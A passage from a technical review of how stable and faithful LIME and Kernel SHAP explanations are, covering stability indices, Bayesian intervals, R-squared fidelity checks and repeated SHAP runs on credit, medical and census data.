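The paper's printed condition for overlap has a union sign where it should have an intersection sign, so anyone who programs the index has to correct it. The program also has to leave out any feature that only one run selected, because there are no pairs to compare. The average counts every feature equally, which gives rarely selected features a lot of influence. If ten runs all select income and 43 of the 45 pairs overlap, income scores 0.96. If three runs select age and two of the three pairs overlap, age scores 0.67. The CSI for these two features is 0.81, although 45 of the 48 pairs overlap.

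### Two settings on one borrower

Visani and colleagues ran LIME ten times with seven features per explanation. They tried several applicants and published the results for one, whom the model had correctly classed as a good payer.

| Setting | Kernel width | Ridge penalty | VSI | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | 3 | 1 | 89.44% | 92.7% |
| Badly tuned | 1.3 | 0.001 | 14.17% | 57.46% |

In the well-tuned setting, the main reasons in LIME's explanation were the applicant's credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments in the past year, which was zero. Visani and colleagues note that these reasons make financial sense, but warn that the indices measure only whether repeated LIME runs agree with each other.

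The reported VSI of 14.17 per cent cannot come from the procedure described. Ten lists of seven features fill 70 places, so with only 20 features to choose from, some must recur. Even when the features are spread as evenly as possible, each pair of lists shares two on average, which gives a VSI of 28.6 per cent. The run that produced 14.17 per cent must have differed from the description, for example by using shorter lists or a model with more features. The badly tuned setting may well have been much less stable, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

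The experiment also changed the kernel width and the ridge penalty together, and the two interact. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the penalty starts to matter when a small kernel width pushes the weights towards zero. A rough calculation assumes 20 independent, normally distributed features, an applicant at a typical distance from the average, and 5,000 sampled points weighted by the kernel in the standard software. At a width of 3, the weights add up to about 640, so a penalty of 1 is negligible. At a width of 1.3, they add up to about 1.2, and a penalty of 1 would affect the fit about as much as all the data. It would make the coefficients steadier by pulling them towards zero, regardless of how the model behaves.

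### What the coefficient index detects

A low CSI looks like evidence of noisy coefficients. Whether it is depends on the intervals. Suppose the variance formula is right, and two independent runs estimate the same coefficient with the same standard error $s$. Their intervals fail to overlap only if the estimates are more than $2\times1.96s=3.92s$ apart. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,s$, so

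$$P(\text{no overlap})=P\!\left(|Z|>\frac{3.92\,s}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)=P(|Z|>2.77)\approx0.006$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The standard error cancels out. If the intervals are correct, the CSI should be about 99.4 per cent however noisy the coefficients are, because noisier coefficients get wider intervals. Visani and colleagues describe non-overlap as a sign of different coefficients "within a 5% error rate", but the rate under these assumptions is about a ninth of that.

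An explanation can therefore have a high CSI and still be useless. If debt has a coefficient of +0.04 ± 0.10 in one run and −0.05 ± 0.10 in the next, the intervals overlap and the pair counts as stable, even though debt helps the applicant in one explanation and hurts in the other.

A low CSI mainly shows that the coefficients vary more than the formula predicts. In the Italian study, the intervals failed to overlap in 7.3 per cent of comparisons in the well-tuned setting and 42.5 per cent in the badly tuned one. Under the same assumptions, the true variation between runs would have to be about 1.5 times what the formula gives to produce the first rate, and about 3.5 times to produce the second. These multiples are approximate because the index averages over features and ridge regression adds some variation of its own.

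One likely cause is that the formula assumes a point's error variance is inversely proportional to its LIME weight, so that a point with a tenth of the weight has ten times the variance. But LIME's weights express relevance, not noise. If the surrogate's errors are about as large near the applicant as far away, the formula overestimates how much information the fit contains. The effective number of points is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. In the calculation above, 5,000 points are equivalent to about 3,800 at a width of 3 but only 150 at a width of 1.3. This could explain much of the low score in the badly tuned setting, but less of the shortfall in the other.

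*Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (Ahn, Grana and colleagues, 2023) also found regression intervals too narrow. The researchers fitted local surrogates to a known function of four variables and compared the intervals with the correct answers. At one randomly chosen point, the standard 95 per cent intervals were too narrow for all but one variable. Across many settings, the share of intervals that contained the correct answer levelled off at around 80 per cent, even as the intervals grew wider. The intervals are calculated as if the surrogate were correct apart from random noise, but much of the error comes from fitting a simple curve to a more complicated function. The study did not test the CSI, and its test was stricter because it compared each interval with the function's true slope rather than with another run.

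The standard deviation of each coefficient across the ten runs is a more direct measure of noise. It shows how much the reason given to an applicant varies, and calculating it doesn't require a variance formula. Dividing it by the average standard error from that formula shows whether the intervals can be trusted. Ten runs give the standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so more runs are worthwhile for close decisions.

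Others have adopted the indices. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses both to assess its own version of LIME. The original software is available on PyPI as *Stability Indices for LIME*, but it handles only tabular data. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) still describes the field as lacking standardised methods of evaluation. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes another index, on which LIME scored between 0.64 and 0.79 for four tree-based models of German loan data. Those scores are on a different scale from the CSI, so a lender cannot compare them with the Italian results.

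### Reporting the uncertainty itself

Instead of converting intervals into a score, an explainer can show them to the user. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, did this with BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP that use Bayesian regression. They assume that the model's output at a sampled point $z$ is

$$f(z)=\phi^\top z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

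where $\phi$ holds the attributions, $\varepsilon$ is the surrogate's error and $\pi_x(z)$ is the point's weight. Starting from a vague prior on the size of the errors, the method works out a probability distribution for each attribution. The centre of that distribution is the number that LIME or Kernel SHAP would have reported for the same points. Around it, the method gives a 95 per cent credible interval, a range that contains the attribution with 95 per cent probability if the assumptions hold.

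Slack and colleagues show the benefit on a model that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested. With 100 sampled points, the intervals of the leading features overlapped, so it was unclear which mattered most. With 2,000 points, the intervals were much narrower, and being female was clearly the most important feature. Ordinary LIME would have produced a ranking both times with no sign of uncertainty, and the two rankings contradicted each other.

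The intervals also help to decide how many points to sample. After a trial run with $n_0$ points, the number still needed is

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-n_0$$

where $s^2$ is the average weighted squared error, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight and $W$ is the precision wanted. Take a trial of 200 points with $s^2=0.02$ and $\bar\pi=0.5$. For $W=0.02$ the formula asks for about 1,340 more points, and halving $W$ would quadruple the total. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but their derivation sets it equal to 1.96 standard errors, which is half the width. Someone who wants an interval 0.04 wide and enters 0.04 would stop after about 380 points in all, with an interval twice as wide as intended.

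The formula predicted the resulting widths well on images of the handwritten digit 4. At the stricter levels of precision, the number of extra points ranged from 200 to 20,000 across images. A single default sample size will therefore be larger than necessary for some instances and too small for others.

Slack and colleagues also reported that their explanations changed 53 per cent less, on average, than those of LIME and SHAP when they altered the input slightly. In that comparison, the Bayesian versions chose their points differently, querying the model mostly where the surrogate's prediction was least certain. The intervals cannot explain the difference, because the Bayesian and original versions give identical attributions when they use the same points. BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on German loan data.

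### Coverage

Well-calibrated 95 per cent intervals contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. Slack and colleagues tested calibration with 100 sampled points per explanation. BayesLIME's intervals contained the reference value 91.4 to 97.2 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, and BayesSHAP's 87.9 to 98.4 per cent. On the German loan data, the rates were 96.9 per cent for BayesLIME and 89.6 per cent for BayesSHAP.

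The reference value in this test was the attribution from the same method with 10,000 points, so good coverage shows only that the interval predicts what more sampling would give. The attribution may still not match the model. BayesLIME makes the same assumption about distant points as the CSI's formula, so a narrow kernel could make its intervals too narrow as well.

Ahn and colleagues tested BayesLIME on a harder task, in which it had only a fixed set of model outputs, as when a lender has past scores but cannot query the model. They compared its intervals with the function's true slopes. Coverage exceeded 80 per cent only when the intervals were impractically wide. They stress that BayesLIME was designed for unlimited queries, so this result applies only to fixed datasets.

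Their alternative is a bootstrap that takes the recorded cases closest to the applicant, fits a curved surrogate to a random subset of them, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting attributions. It reached higher coverage than BayesLIME at practical widths, but it doesn't capture the error from a surrogate with the wrong shape. For example, a straight line fitted to a long stretch of a sine wave is nearly flat in every subset, so the interval becomes narrow around the wrong slope.

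Rounding causes a different problem. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied a commercial decision model that returns probabilities rounded to two decimals. None of the methods they tested gave calibrated intervals for the effect of a single word. A lender who buys scores from an outside supplier may face the same difficulty, because rounding can hide a small effect.

### What the intervals leave out

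BayesLIME reports the surrogate's misfit separately from the attributions' intervals. As the number of points grows, the intervals shrink to zero, while the error term converges to the surrogate's remaining bias. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that this bias generally persists in tabular LIME even when the model is linear. A user who sees only the intervals would miss this bias. Slack and colleagues propose measuring misfit by the probability density of a zero error. This measure ranks explanations of the same prediction, but it has no natural scale for a loan officer to read.

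The intervals can also understate the uncertainty about which features belong in the list. When BayesLIME reports only the top few features, it selects them first and then calculates the intervals as if that selection were certain. A rerun could replace one of these features, and the interval around its coefficient would not show this. Repeated runs and the VSI are still useful for detecting such replacements.

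Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos point out in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI* that separate intervals also hide how attributions vary together. SHAP values have a fixed total, so if the value for savings rises in one run, the total for the other features must fall. Tang and colleagues summarise each run in one number. They reveal the features to the model in order of importance and add up the squared distances between the average output and the actual prediction at each step. Repeated runs then give an interval for the whole explanation. On three datasets, this interval widened as expected when they reduced the sampling. However, the interval doesn't show which feature changed, and two different rankings can produce the same number.

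All these intervals also assume fixed explainer settings, so they don't reflect the changes that a different kernel width can cause, including changes of sign.

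## The R-squared of the surrogate as a fidelity check

The local R-squared compares LIME's surrogate with the model, whereas stability checks compare LIME explanations with one another. Patel notes that LIME reports this score by default and that it is often the only measure of quality a user sees. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to fault detection in energy systems, treats a high score as evidence that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. That inference can fail in several ways, and an explanation with a low score can still be useful.

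### What the score measures

For sampled points $z_i$ with weights $\pi_i$, model $f$ and surrogate $g$, the score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. The numerator is the surrogate's squared error, and the denominator is the error of always answering $\bar f$. A score of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every output, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant. On points that played no part in the fit, the score can be negative.

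A high score therefore means that a linear function fits these sampled points well under these weights, but the surrogate may still miss what makes the model accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate's R-squared was 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression. This surrogate covered the whole dataset rather than one person's neighbourhood, but R-squared has the same meaning in both cases.

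### Why a wider kernel lowers the score

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, use the R-squared to choose the kernel width. LIME's default width is $\kappa = 0.75\sqrt d$ for $d$ features, measured in standard deviations. By default, a point at distance $r$ gets weight $\exp(-r^2/2\kappa^2)$ (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025, *Green LIME*). For a typical instance and a typical sampled point, $r^2$ is about $2d$, so the point gets about $e^{-16/9}$, or 17 per cent, of the full weight, regardless of the number of features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider this default too wide to be truly local.

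A smooth curve looks straight from close up and bends over longer distances. Suppose that at distance $u$ from the instance, the model's output changes by $au+cu^2/2$, where $a$ is the slope and $c$ the curvature. If the weighted points follow a normal distribution around the instance with standard deviation $s$, the best line has

$$R^2=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c^2s^2}{2a^2}}$$

With $a=c=1$, the score is 0.96 at $s=0.3$, 0.67 at $s=1$ and 0.33 at $s=2$. To score at least 0.9, $s$ can be no larger than $0.47\,a/|c|$, so the neighbourhood must be narrow wherever the model is flat (small $a$) or sharply curved (large $|c|$).

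Narrowing the neighbourhood has two opposing effects on stability. A line through closely spaced points tilts more easily, which is why Visani and colleagues argue that stability falls as fidelity rises, but the surrogate's errors also shrink. For a smooth model with $d$ features and a narrow kernel of width $h$, the standard deviation of a slope between runs is roughly proportional to $h^{1-d/2}/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of sampled points. Narrowing the kernel makes the slope steadier when there is one feature, but with six, halving the width quadruples the standard deviation, and offsetting this takes 16 times as many points. The trade-off between fidelity and stability therefore depends partly on how many times the user can query the model.

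### How OptiLIME picks a width

OptiLIME asks the user for a target score, such as 0.9, and looks for the widest kernel that meets it. Visani and colleagues turn this into a search for the maximum of

$$\ell(h)=\begin{cases}R^2(h) & \text{if } R^2(h)\le T\\ 2T-R^2(h) & \text{if } R^2(h)>T\end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the target. With a target of 0.9, a width that scores 0.95 gets $\ell=0.85$, the same as a width that scores 0.85. The peak is where the R-squared equals the target. Since each evaluation involves new random points, they use Bayesian optimisation, a search method suited to noisy functions. It tries some random widths and then concentrates on the promising ones.

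Their toy problem has one feature. They took 20 points from the curve $y=x\sin x+10$ between 0 and 10, fitted a polynomial of degree 5 and treated it as the model to explain. For every point, the R-squared fell and the Coefficients Stability Index rose as the kernel widened. Smooth S-shaped curves matched these trends with average errors of 0.005 and 0.026. With a target R-squared of 0.9, 20 random widths and 40 refinements, the search settled on a width near 0.3 for the example they show, while the default is 0.75. Stadler and colleagues agree that the default is too wide for this curve and find that even 0.5 covers a stretch that bends noticeably. The rise in the stability index is weaker evidence. With one feature, the slope itself should get steadier at narrow widths, so the index probably fell there because its intervals were too narrow.

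The medical test used NHANES I, a survey with 79 clinical features for 14,407 people. A gradient-boosted tree model predicted the risk of death over twenty years. Visani and colleagues explained its predictions for two randomly chosen people, aged 65 and 49, with a target R-squared of 0.9. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the 65-year-old and by 0.79 for the 49-year-old. Being male added 3.04 points for the older person, and being female subtracted 1.49 for the younger. The younger person needed a slightly narrower kernel and had lower stability scores. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

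These explanations are medically plausible, but two people are too few to show how often the method works, and Visani and colleagues had no correct coefficients to compare them with. Their argument for the trade-off also assumes a smooth model, whereas the output of a tree model jumps. If the instance lies exactly on a jump between two flat stretches, the best line has an R-squared of $2/\pi$, or 0.64, at every width, so no kernel can reach 0.9. If the model is exactly linear, a surrogate fitted without a penalty has an R-squared of 1 at every width, so $\ell$ is always 0.8 and the search has no basis for choosing a width.

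Gaudel et al. found a further exception in a random forest trained on wine data. The R-squared did not always move in one direction as the width increased, and it reached at most 0.6 for the two instances they plotted. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero because almost all the weight fell on the instance itself. A user who wanted an R-squared of 0.9 for either instance would need a different kind of surrogate or a different way of sampling.

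### The default penalty distorts narrow fits

LIME's ridge regression has a default penalty of 1. Such a penalty helps when data are noisy, but Visani and colleagues point out that LIME's data have no noise, because every sampled output comes directly from the model. The penalty distorts the regression most when the kernel is narrow, because it then outweighs the data.

For one feature, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ multiplies the ordinary slope by $S/(S+\lambda)$, where $S$ is the weighted sum of the feature's squared distances from its weighted mean. If the model is exactly linear, the R-squared is then $1-(\lambda/(S+\lambda))^2$.

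| $S$, with a penalty of 1 | Share of the true slope | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 0.99 |
| 2.16 | 68% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.17 |

A surrogate can therefore reach an R-squared of 0.9 while understating the slope by almost a third. Visani and colleagues recommend ordinary linear regression instead, and Stadler and colleagues also drop the penalty. Dropping the penalty removes the shrinkage but still leaves too few points near the instance. If fewer points than features have substantial weight, an unpenalised fit is erratic or has no unique solution. Sampling more points close to the instance fixes this.

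### An important feature with a score of zero

When a linear surrogate explains the model $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=0$, using points sampled symmetrically around zero, the best line is flat because positive and negative values of $x$ raise the output equally. Its slope and R-squared are both 0, even though the output depends only on $x$. Narrowing the kernel doesn't help, because the slope $a$ in the formula above is zero.

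The score indicates a problem here but doesn't identify it. A reader who sees a coefficient of zero may conclude that $x$ is irrelevant when only its linear effect is absent. If the model also contains a small linear term, as in $x^2+0.1y$, LIME ranks $y$ above $x$.

LIME's default bins change the result. If $x$ has a standard normal distribution and the instance is just above zero, its bin runs from 0 to 0.67. The average output is 0.14 in that bin and 1.29 outside it, so LIME gives $x$ a coefficient of about −1.14. This coefficient correctly shows that $x$ is important, so it would be a mistake to discard the explanation because its R-squared at the default width is only about 0.2.

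### A score of 0.99 with a random second place

Suppose we explain the model $f=10a+bc$ at zero, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent standard normal inputs. The variance of $10a$ is 100 and the variance of $bc$ is 1. A linear surrogate reproduces $10a$ perfectly but none of $bc$, so its R-squared is 100/101, or about 0.99.

The expected coefficients of $b$ and $c$ are both zero, because raising $b$ increases the output when $c$ is positive and decreases it when $c$ is negative. In a run with 5,000 equally weighted points, each coefficient differs from zero by sampling error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3/5000}$, or 0.024. The seed determines which of them ranks second and what sign it has. Two runs agree on the top two features only half the time.

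A feature that the model ignores can even rank second. As Garreau and von Luxburg observe, the coefficients of unused features differ from zero only because of sampling noise. If the data include an unused fourth input $e$, its coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.014 and is larger than those of both $b$ and $c$ in about one run in six.

This doesn't show in the overall score because $a$ accounts for nearly all of it. A more informative check is to record how much each listed feature adds to the R-squared. Here $a$ adds 0.99, while $b$ typically adds less than 0.00001. Rerunning LIME would also show the problem. Neither check would show that $b$ and $c$ matter jointly, because a linear surrogate has no term for their product.

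### Good fits in the wrong places

LIME samples the features independently, so a surrogate can get a high R-squared on combinations of feature values that no real person has. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are two standardised records of the same income, which always agree in real data, and the model is $f=10(a-b)+a^2$. A linear surrogate fitted to independently sampled points has coefficients of 10 and −10 and an R-squared of 0.99. For real applicants, $a$ equals $b$ and the surrogate's two terms cancel, so it predicts the same value for everyone while the model's output varies with $a^2$, and its R-squared is 0.

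*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured how often sampling produces impossible records, using five numerical features from census data, including capital gains and capital losses. Independent normal sampling broke a physical constraint in 72.9 per cent of the generated records, mostly through negative gains or losses. When the sampling preserved correlations between features, the rate was 73.2 per cent. The rates are this high because most people have zero for both amounts, so each sampled amount is negative half the time, and at least one is negative three times out of four.

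The rate depends heavily on the features. In another test, Burger kept age and working hours but replaced the other three features, including capital gains and losses, with four categories such as occupation. With those six features, LIME's own sampler broke a physical constraint in only 0.2 per cent of records. Even so, a detector of unusual records flagged 35.9 per cent of LIME's points, compared with 10.1 per cent of records from real people that were not in its training data. Such points can help a tester learn how the model treats unusual inputs, but a score computed on them doesn't establish how well the surrogate describes real applicants.

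The surrogate's R-squared can also depend mainly on points far from the instance. In another experiment, Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points and explained 50 instances near the boundary between the classes. Burger then scored the surrogates on new points at different distances from the instance, using a measure called Target-Model Skill. It works like R-squared, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant.

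| Distance from the instance | Share of points | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.795 |
| All points | 100% | 0.054 | 0.742 |

The surrogates were poor where the explanation should apply, despite a seemingly respectable overall skill of 0.742. They were logistic regressions without LIME's distance weights, and the boundary is hard for a simple model to fit, so ordinary LIME may do better elsewhere.

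In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern with LIME itself. They used the AUC to compare LIME's surrogate with the model's classifications inside a small sphere around each instance. The AUC is the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point from one class above a random point from the other, so guessing would score 0.5. On data about credit-card defaults, LIME scored 0.67 with its standard width and 0.70 with a narrower width tuned for the dataset. Sampling around the nearest point where the model changes its decision raised the AUC to 0.85. That approach is promising for refused applicants, although it describes the nearest boundary rather than the applicant's own position.

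### Equal scores for different explanations

Patel's study of census records shows that the R-squared can stay almost the same when an explanation changes. Patel kept a random forest fixed but replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands of either equal width or equal numbers of people. Across 5,400 LIME explanations, the median R-squared stayed between 0.543 and 0.545. But with three bands of equal width, age's coefficient typically changed 3.2 times as much as it did between reruns on the original data. With three bands of equal numbers of people, the ratio was 1.15. In the other four conditions, the change was no larger than the variation between reruns.

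The score stayed constant because a line could fit the model's new behaviour about as well as the old, even though the model received different information about age. Someone monitoring only the R-squared would have missed the change. Switching on LIME's own bins raised the median R-squared to about 0.62, but this does not prove that the explanation improved, because the surrogate then describes bins instead of exact values.

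To compare explanations of the same model directly, Burger took each of 250 people in the census data and fitted linear surrogates to points from different samplers. Burger then tested all the surrogates on the 50 real people in a separate set who were most similar to that person.

| Sampling method | Squared error on real people | Top feature differs from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Real nearby records (reference) | 0.0064 | – |
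| A second draw of the same records | 0.0064 | 8.0% |
| Nearby records with every column shuffled | 0.0066 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 90.0% |

Shuffling broke the links between features and changed the main reason given for one person in five, yet the errors were almost equal. A reader therefore can't use fidelity to the model's outputs to decide which of two equally accurate surrogates to believe. LIME's own sampler did worse on both measures, but it covered a much wider area than the others, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of independent sampling.

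High stability does not show that a surrogate is faithful. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, explained a neural network trained on Californian house prices. The linear surrogate had a fidelity of only 0.297, measured as an R-squared without distance weights, but a stability of 0.999, measured as the cosine similarity between repeated explanations. Both are possible because enough samples can give a precise estimate of the best-fitting line even when no line fits well. For one feature and errors with constant variance, the standard deviation of the estimated slope relative to its size is about $\sqrt{(1-R^2)/(nR^2)}$. With an R-squared of 0.297 and 5,000 points, that is about 2 per cent.

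### Whether non-linear surrogates help

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos propose replacing the line with a neural decision tree. Their method fits an ordinary decision tree to the sampled points, turns its abrupt yes-or-no splits into gradual transitions, and then adjusts the result to match the model more closely. They tested it on eight datasets, of which these four show the range:

| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
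|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fitted better than the linear model on seven of the eight datasets, all but Ames housing. On most datasets, its explanations also varied more between runs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation may raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but that would help only users who generate several explanations and have a way to choose among them. Their version of OptiLIME scored 0.298 on California housing, hardly better than plain LIME. They describe this version as rewarding fidelity and stability together, so its score may not show how the original rule, which uses a fixed target, would perform.

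Shrestha and colleagues sampled points directly from a ball around the instance and fitted a spline, a surrogate made of straight pieces that join at bends. Across five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths, the surrogate's typical error was on average 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that uses similar sampling but keeps a linear surrogate, had already reduced the error by 47.0 per cent, so better sampling may account for much of the gain.

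On credit data with a neural network and the default width, the errors were 0.650 for LIME, 0.321 for LEMON and 0.308 for the spline. LIME's error is suspiciously high because the model outputs probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. Part of the difference may come from how the comparison applied LIME to the test points.

A better fit also doesn't guarantee a better attribution, because the user sees numbers extracted from the surrogate, not the surrogate. In their proof that explanations change smoothly, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define the explanation as the surrogate's slope at the instance. A perfect surrogate for $x^2$ has an R-squared of 1 but a slope of 0 at $x=0$, so $x$ would appear irrelevant there. The slopes for $b$ and $c$ in $10a+bc$ are also zero at the centre, where $b=c=0$.

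The spline has a similar problem. It can represent the straight line $x$ as one piece for positive values with a coefficient of +1 and another for negative values with a coefficient of −1. Software that added these coefficients would give $x$ an attribution of zero. A non-linear surrogate helps most when the user can see its curve or rules, although these take more effort to read than a ranked list. The surrogate also needs testing on fresh points, because a flexible model can partly memorise the points it was fitted to.

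### Why Kernel SHAP's error is always near zero

Kernel SHAP also has a reconstruction error, which resembles a fidelity score. It is the difference between the model's prediction and the sum of the average prediction and all the attributions. In Patel's 3,240 Kernel SHAP explanations, this error never exceeded $2.2\times10^{-16}$, which is rounding error.

This follows from completeness, which Kernel SHAP imposes on every fit. One way to impose it is to estimate all the attributions except one and give the last feature whatever remains of the total. The attributions then add up correctly even if the other estimates are random numbers. In the loan example from the first section, replacing all three attributions with −0.10 keeps the total at −0.30 and the reconstruction error at zero, but it makes the applicant's good payment history a reason for refusal.

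Even exact Shapley values match the model only when no features are known or when all of them are. For payment history and loan size together, the attributions imply a prediction of 0.60 + 0.095 − 0.24 = 0.455, but the model's average prediction with those two features known is 0.55. The gap arises because the features interact, and the reconstruction error does not measure it. A LIME score of 0.545 and a Kernel SHAP error of zero therefore do not justify preferring SHAP.

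### Whether any cut-off is defensible

Visani and colleagues call an R-squared of 0.9 reasonable but don't derive it from the consequences of a wrong explanation. Burger argues that no universal threshold exists, because the acceptable error depends on the application. To test this use of R-squared, Gaudel et al. applied LIME to models simple enough to reveal which features they used, and chose the kernel width with the highest average R-squared. Recall is the share of the features used by the model that LIME also listed.

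| Data and model | R-squared | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes, decision tree | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Rearrest, decision tree | 0.36 | 0.65 |

A cut-off of 0.9 would reject the explanations with the best recall. But Gaudel et al. also found that the width with the highest R-squared was usually a good choice for recovering a model's important features. The score is more useful for comparing widths on one model than for deciding whether an explanation is good enough. Even on one model, the best width can differ between instances. For three instances classified by a deep network from star brightness over time, the best widths for Gaudel et al.'s modified version of LIME were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

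A low cut-off is easier to defend if it triggers further investigation rather than automatic rejection. A score near zero means the linear coefficients describe very little of the model's behaviour in the sampled region, so the user should look for curves and interactions before passing the list on. No high cut-off can justify automatic acceptance, because second place was random even at a score of 0.99.

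For a lender, the surrogate's error, measured in the units of the prediction, is often more informative than its R-squared. Suppose a model's repayment probabilities vary around one applicant with a standard deviation of 0.20. An R-squared of 0.9 leaves a typical error of $0.20\times\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.06. If the applicant missed the approval threshold by 0.03, the surrogate may not reproduce the refusal. For another applicant, whose nearby predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.01, an R-squared of 0.5 leaves a typical error of 0.007.

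## Rerunning SHAP on credit and income predictions

Rerunning SHAP shows how much an explanation depends on chance, which checking the total of its attributions does not. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP for thousands of borrowers, patients and census respondents, and published an expanded version of their study in October 2026.

### Five runs with separate seeds

The study covers four public datasets. German Credit has 988 loan applicants, Diabetes has 392 patients, and ACS Income has 45,960 census records from Virginia. Give Me Some Credit is a large set of borrowers, and the researchers explained predictions for 9,000 of them. They trained five types of model on each dataset, from tree-based models to neural networks. Most of the detailed figures are for the FT-Transformer, a neural network that adapts the architecture used in large language models to tabular data.

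To measure variation from the explainer, Hwang and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and ran Kernel SHAP five times per person with different explainer seeds. Each run drew 100 new background rows at random from the training data. To measure variation from training, they fixed the explainer seed and trained the model with different model seeds. Comparing every pair of the five runs gave ten comparisons per borrower, or 90,000 for the 9,000 borrowers.

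Kernel SHAP can also vary because it samples subsets of the features, and Hwang and colleagues did not control this sampling separately. They list this as a limitation, but it matters mainly for German Credit, because on the other datasets Kernel SHAP had a large enough budget to evaluate every subset.

| Dataset | Features | Possible subsets | Subset budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 65,536 | 1,024 |
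| Diabetes | 8 | 256 | 256 |
| ACS Income | 8 | 256 | 256 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Differences between Kernel SHAP runs on the last three datasets should therefore come from the background rows alone.

### Three measures of disagreement

The Euclidean distance between two explanations is the square root of the summed squared differences between their attributions. It measures changes in the size of the attributions, not in their rank.

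Two top-three sets can share three, two, one or no features, so the top-3 Jaccard distance can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

Rank-biased overlap compares two full rankings at every depth, giving most weight to the top. Hwang and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a distance, which for two complete rankings comes to

$$(1-p)\sum_{j=1}^{d-1}p^{j-1}\,(1-A_j)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $A_j$ is the share of the top $j$ features that the rankings have in common. The parameter $p$ controls how slowly the weight falls with depth. The study uses $p=1-1/d$, which spreads the weight over the whole ranking.

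Suppose a model has four features, and the first run gives debts 0.20, income 0.19, savings 0.05 and age 0.04. The table compares this run with three possible second runs.

| Change in the second run | Euclidean | Top-3 Jaccard | Rank-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts and income swap values | 0.014 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Savings and age swap values | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Debts rise to 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

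The Euclidean distance is largest in the third case, where an applicant would read the same reasons in the same order. The top-3 distance does not detect the change of main reason in the first case.

### Null models as yardsticks

Hwang and colleagues judge whether a distance is large by comparing it with the distance a null model gives. Completely random rankings, which are usually used to correct the Jaccard index for chance, would be a poor comparison because two explanations of the same prediction should have something in common.

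For rankings they use the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of features it reverses relative to a central ranking. Its probability is proportional to $q^{m}$, where $m$ is the number of reversed pairs and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With three features and $q=0.4$, the central ranking has a probability of 46 per cent, the two rankings with one reversed pair have 18 per cent each, the two with two reversed pairs have 7 per cent each, and the complete reversal has 3 per cent. The yardstick is the average distance between two rankings drawn independently around the same centre, estimated from 20,000 simulated pairs of rankings.

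For sizes they use a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random. If $T$ is the sum of the absolute attributions, the expected squared Euclidean distance between two random divisions is

$$\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\Bigl(1-\sum_i s_i^2\Bigr)$$

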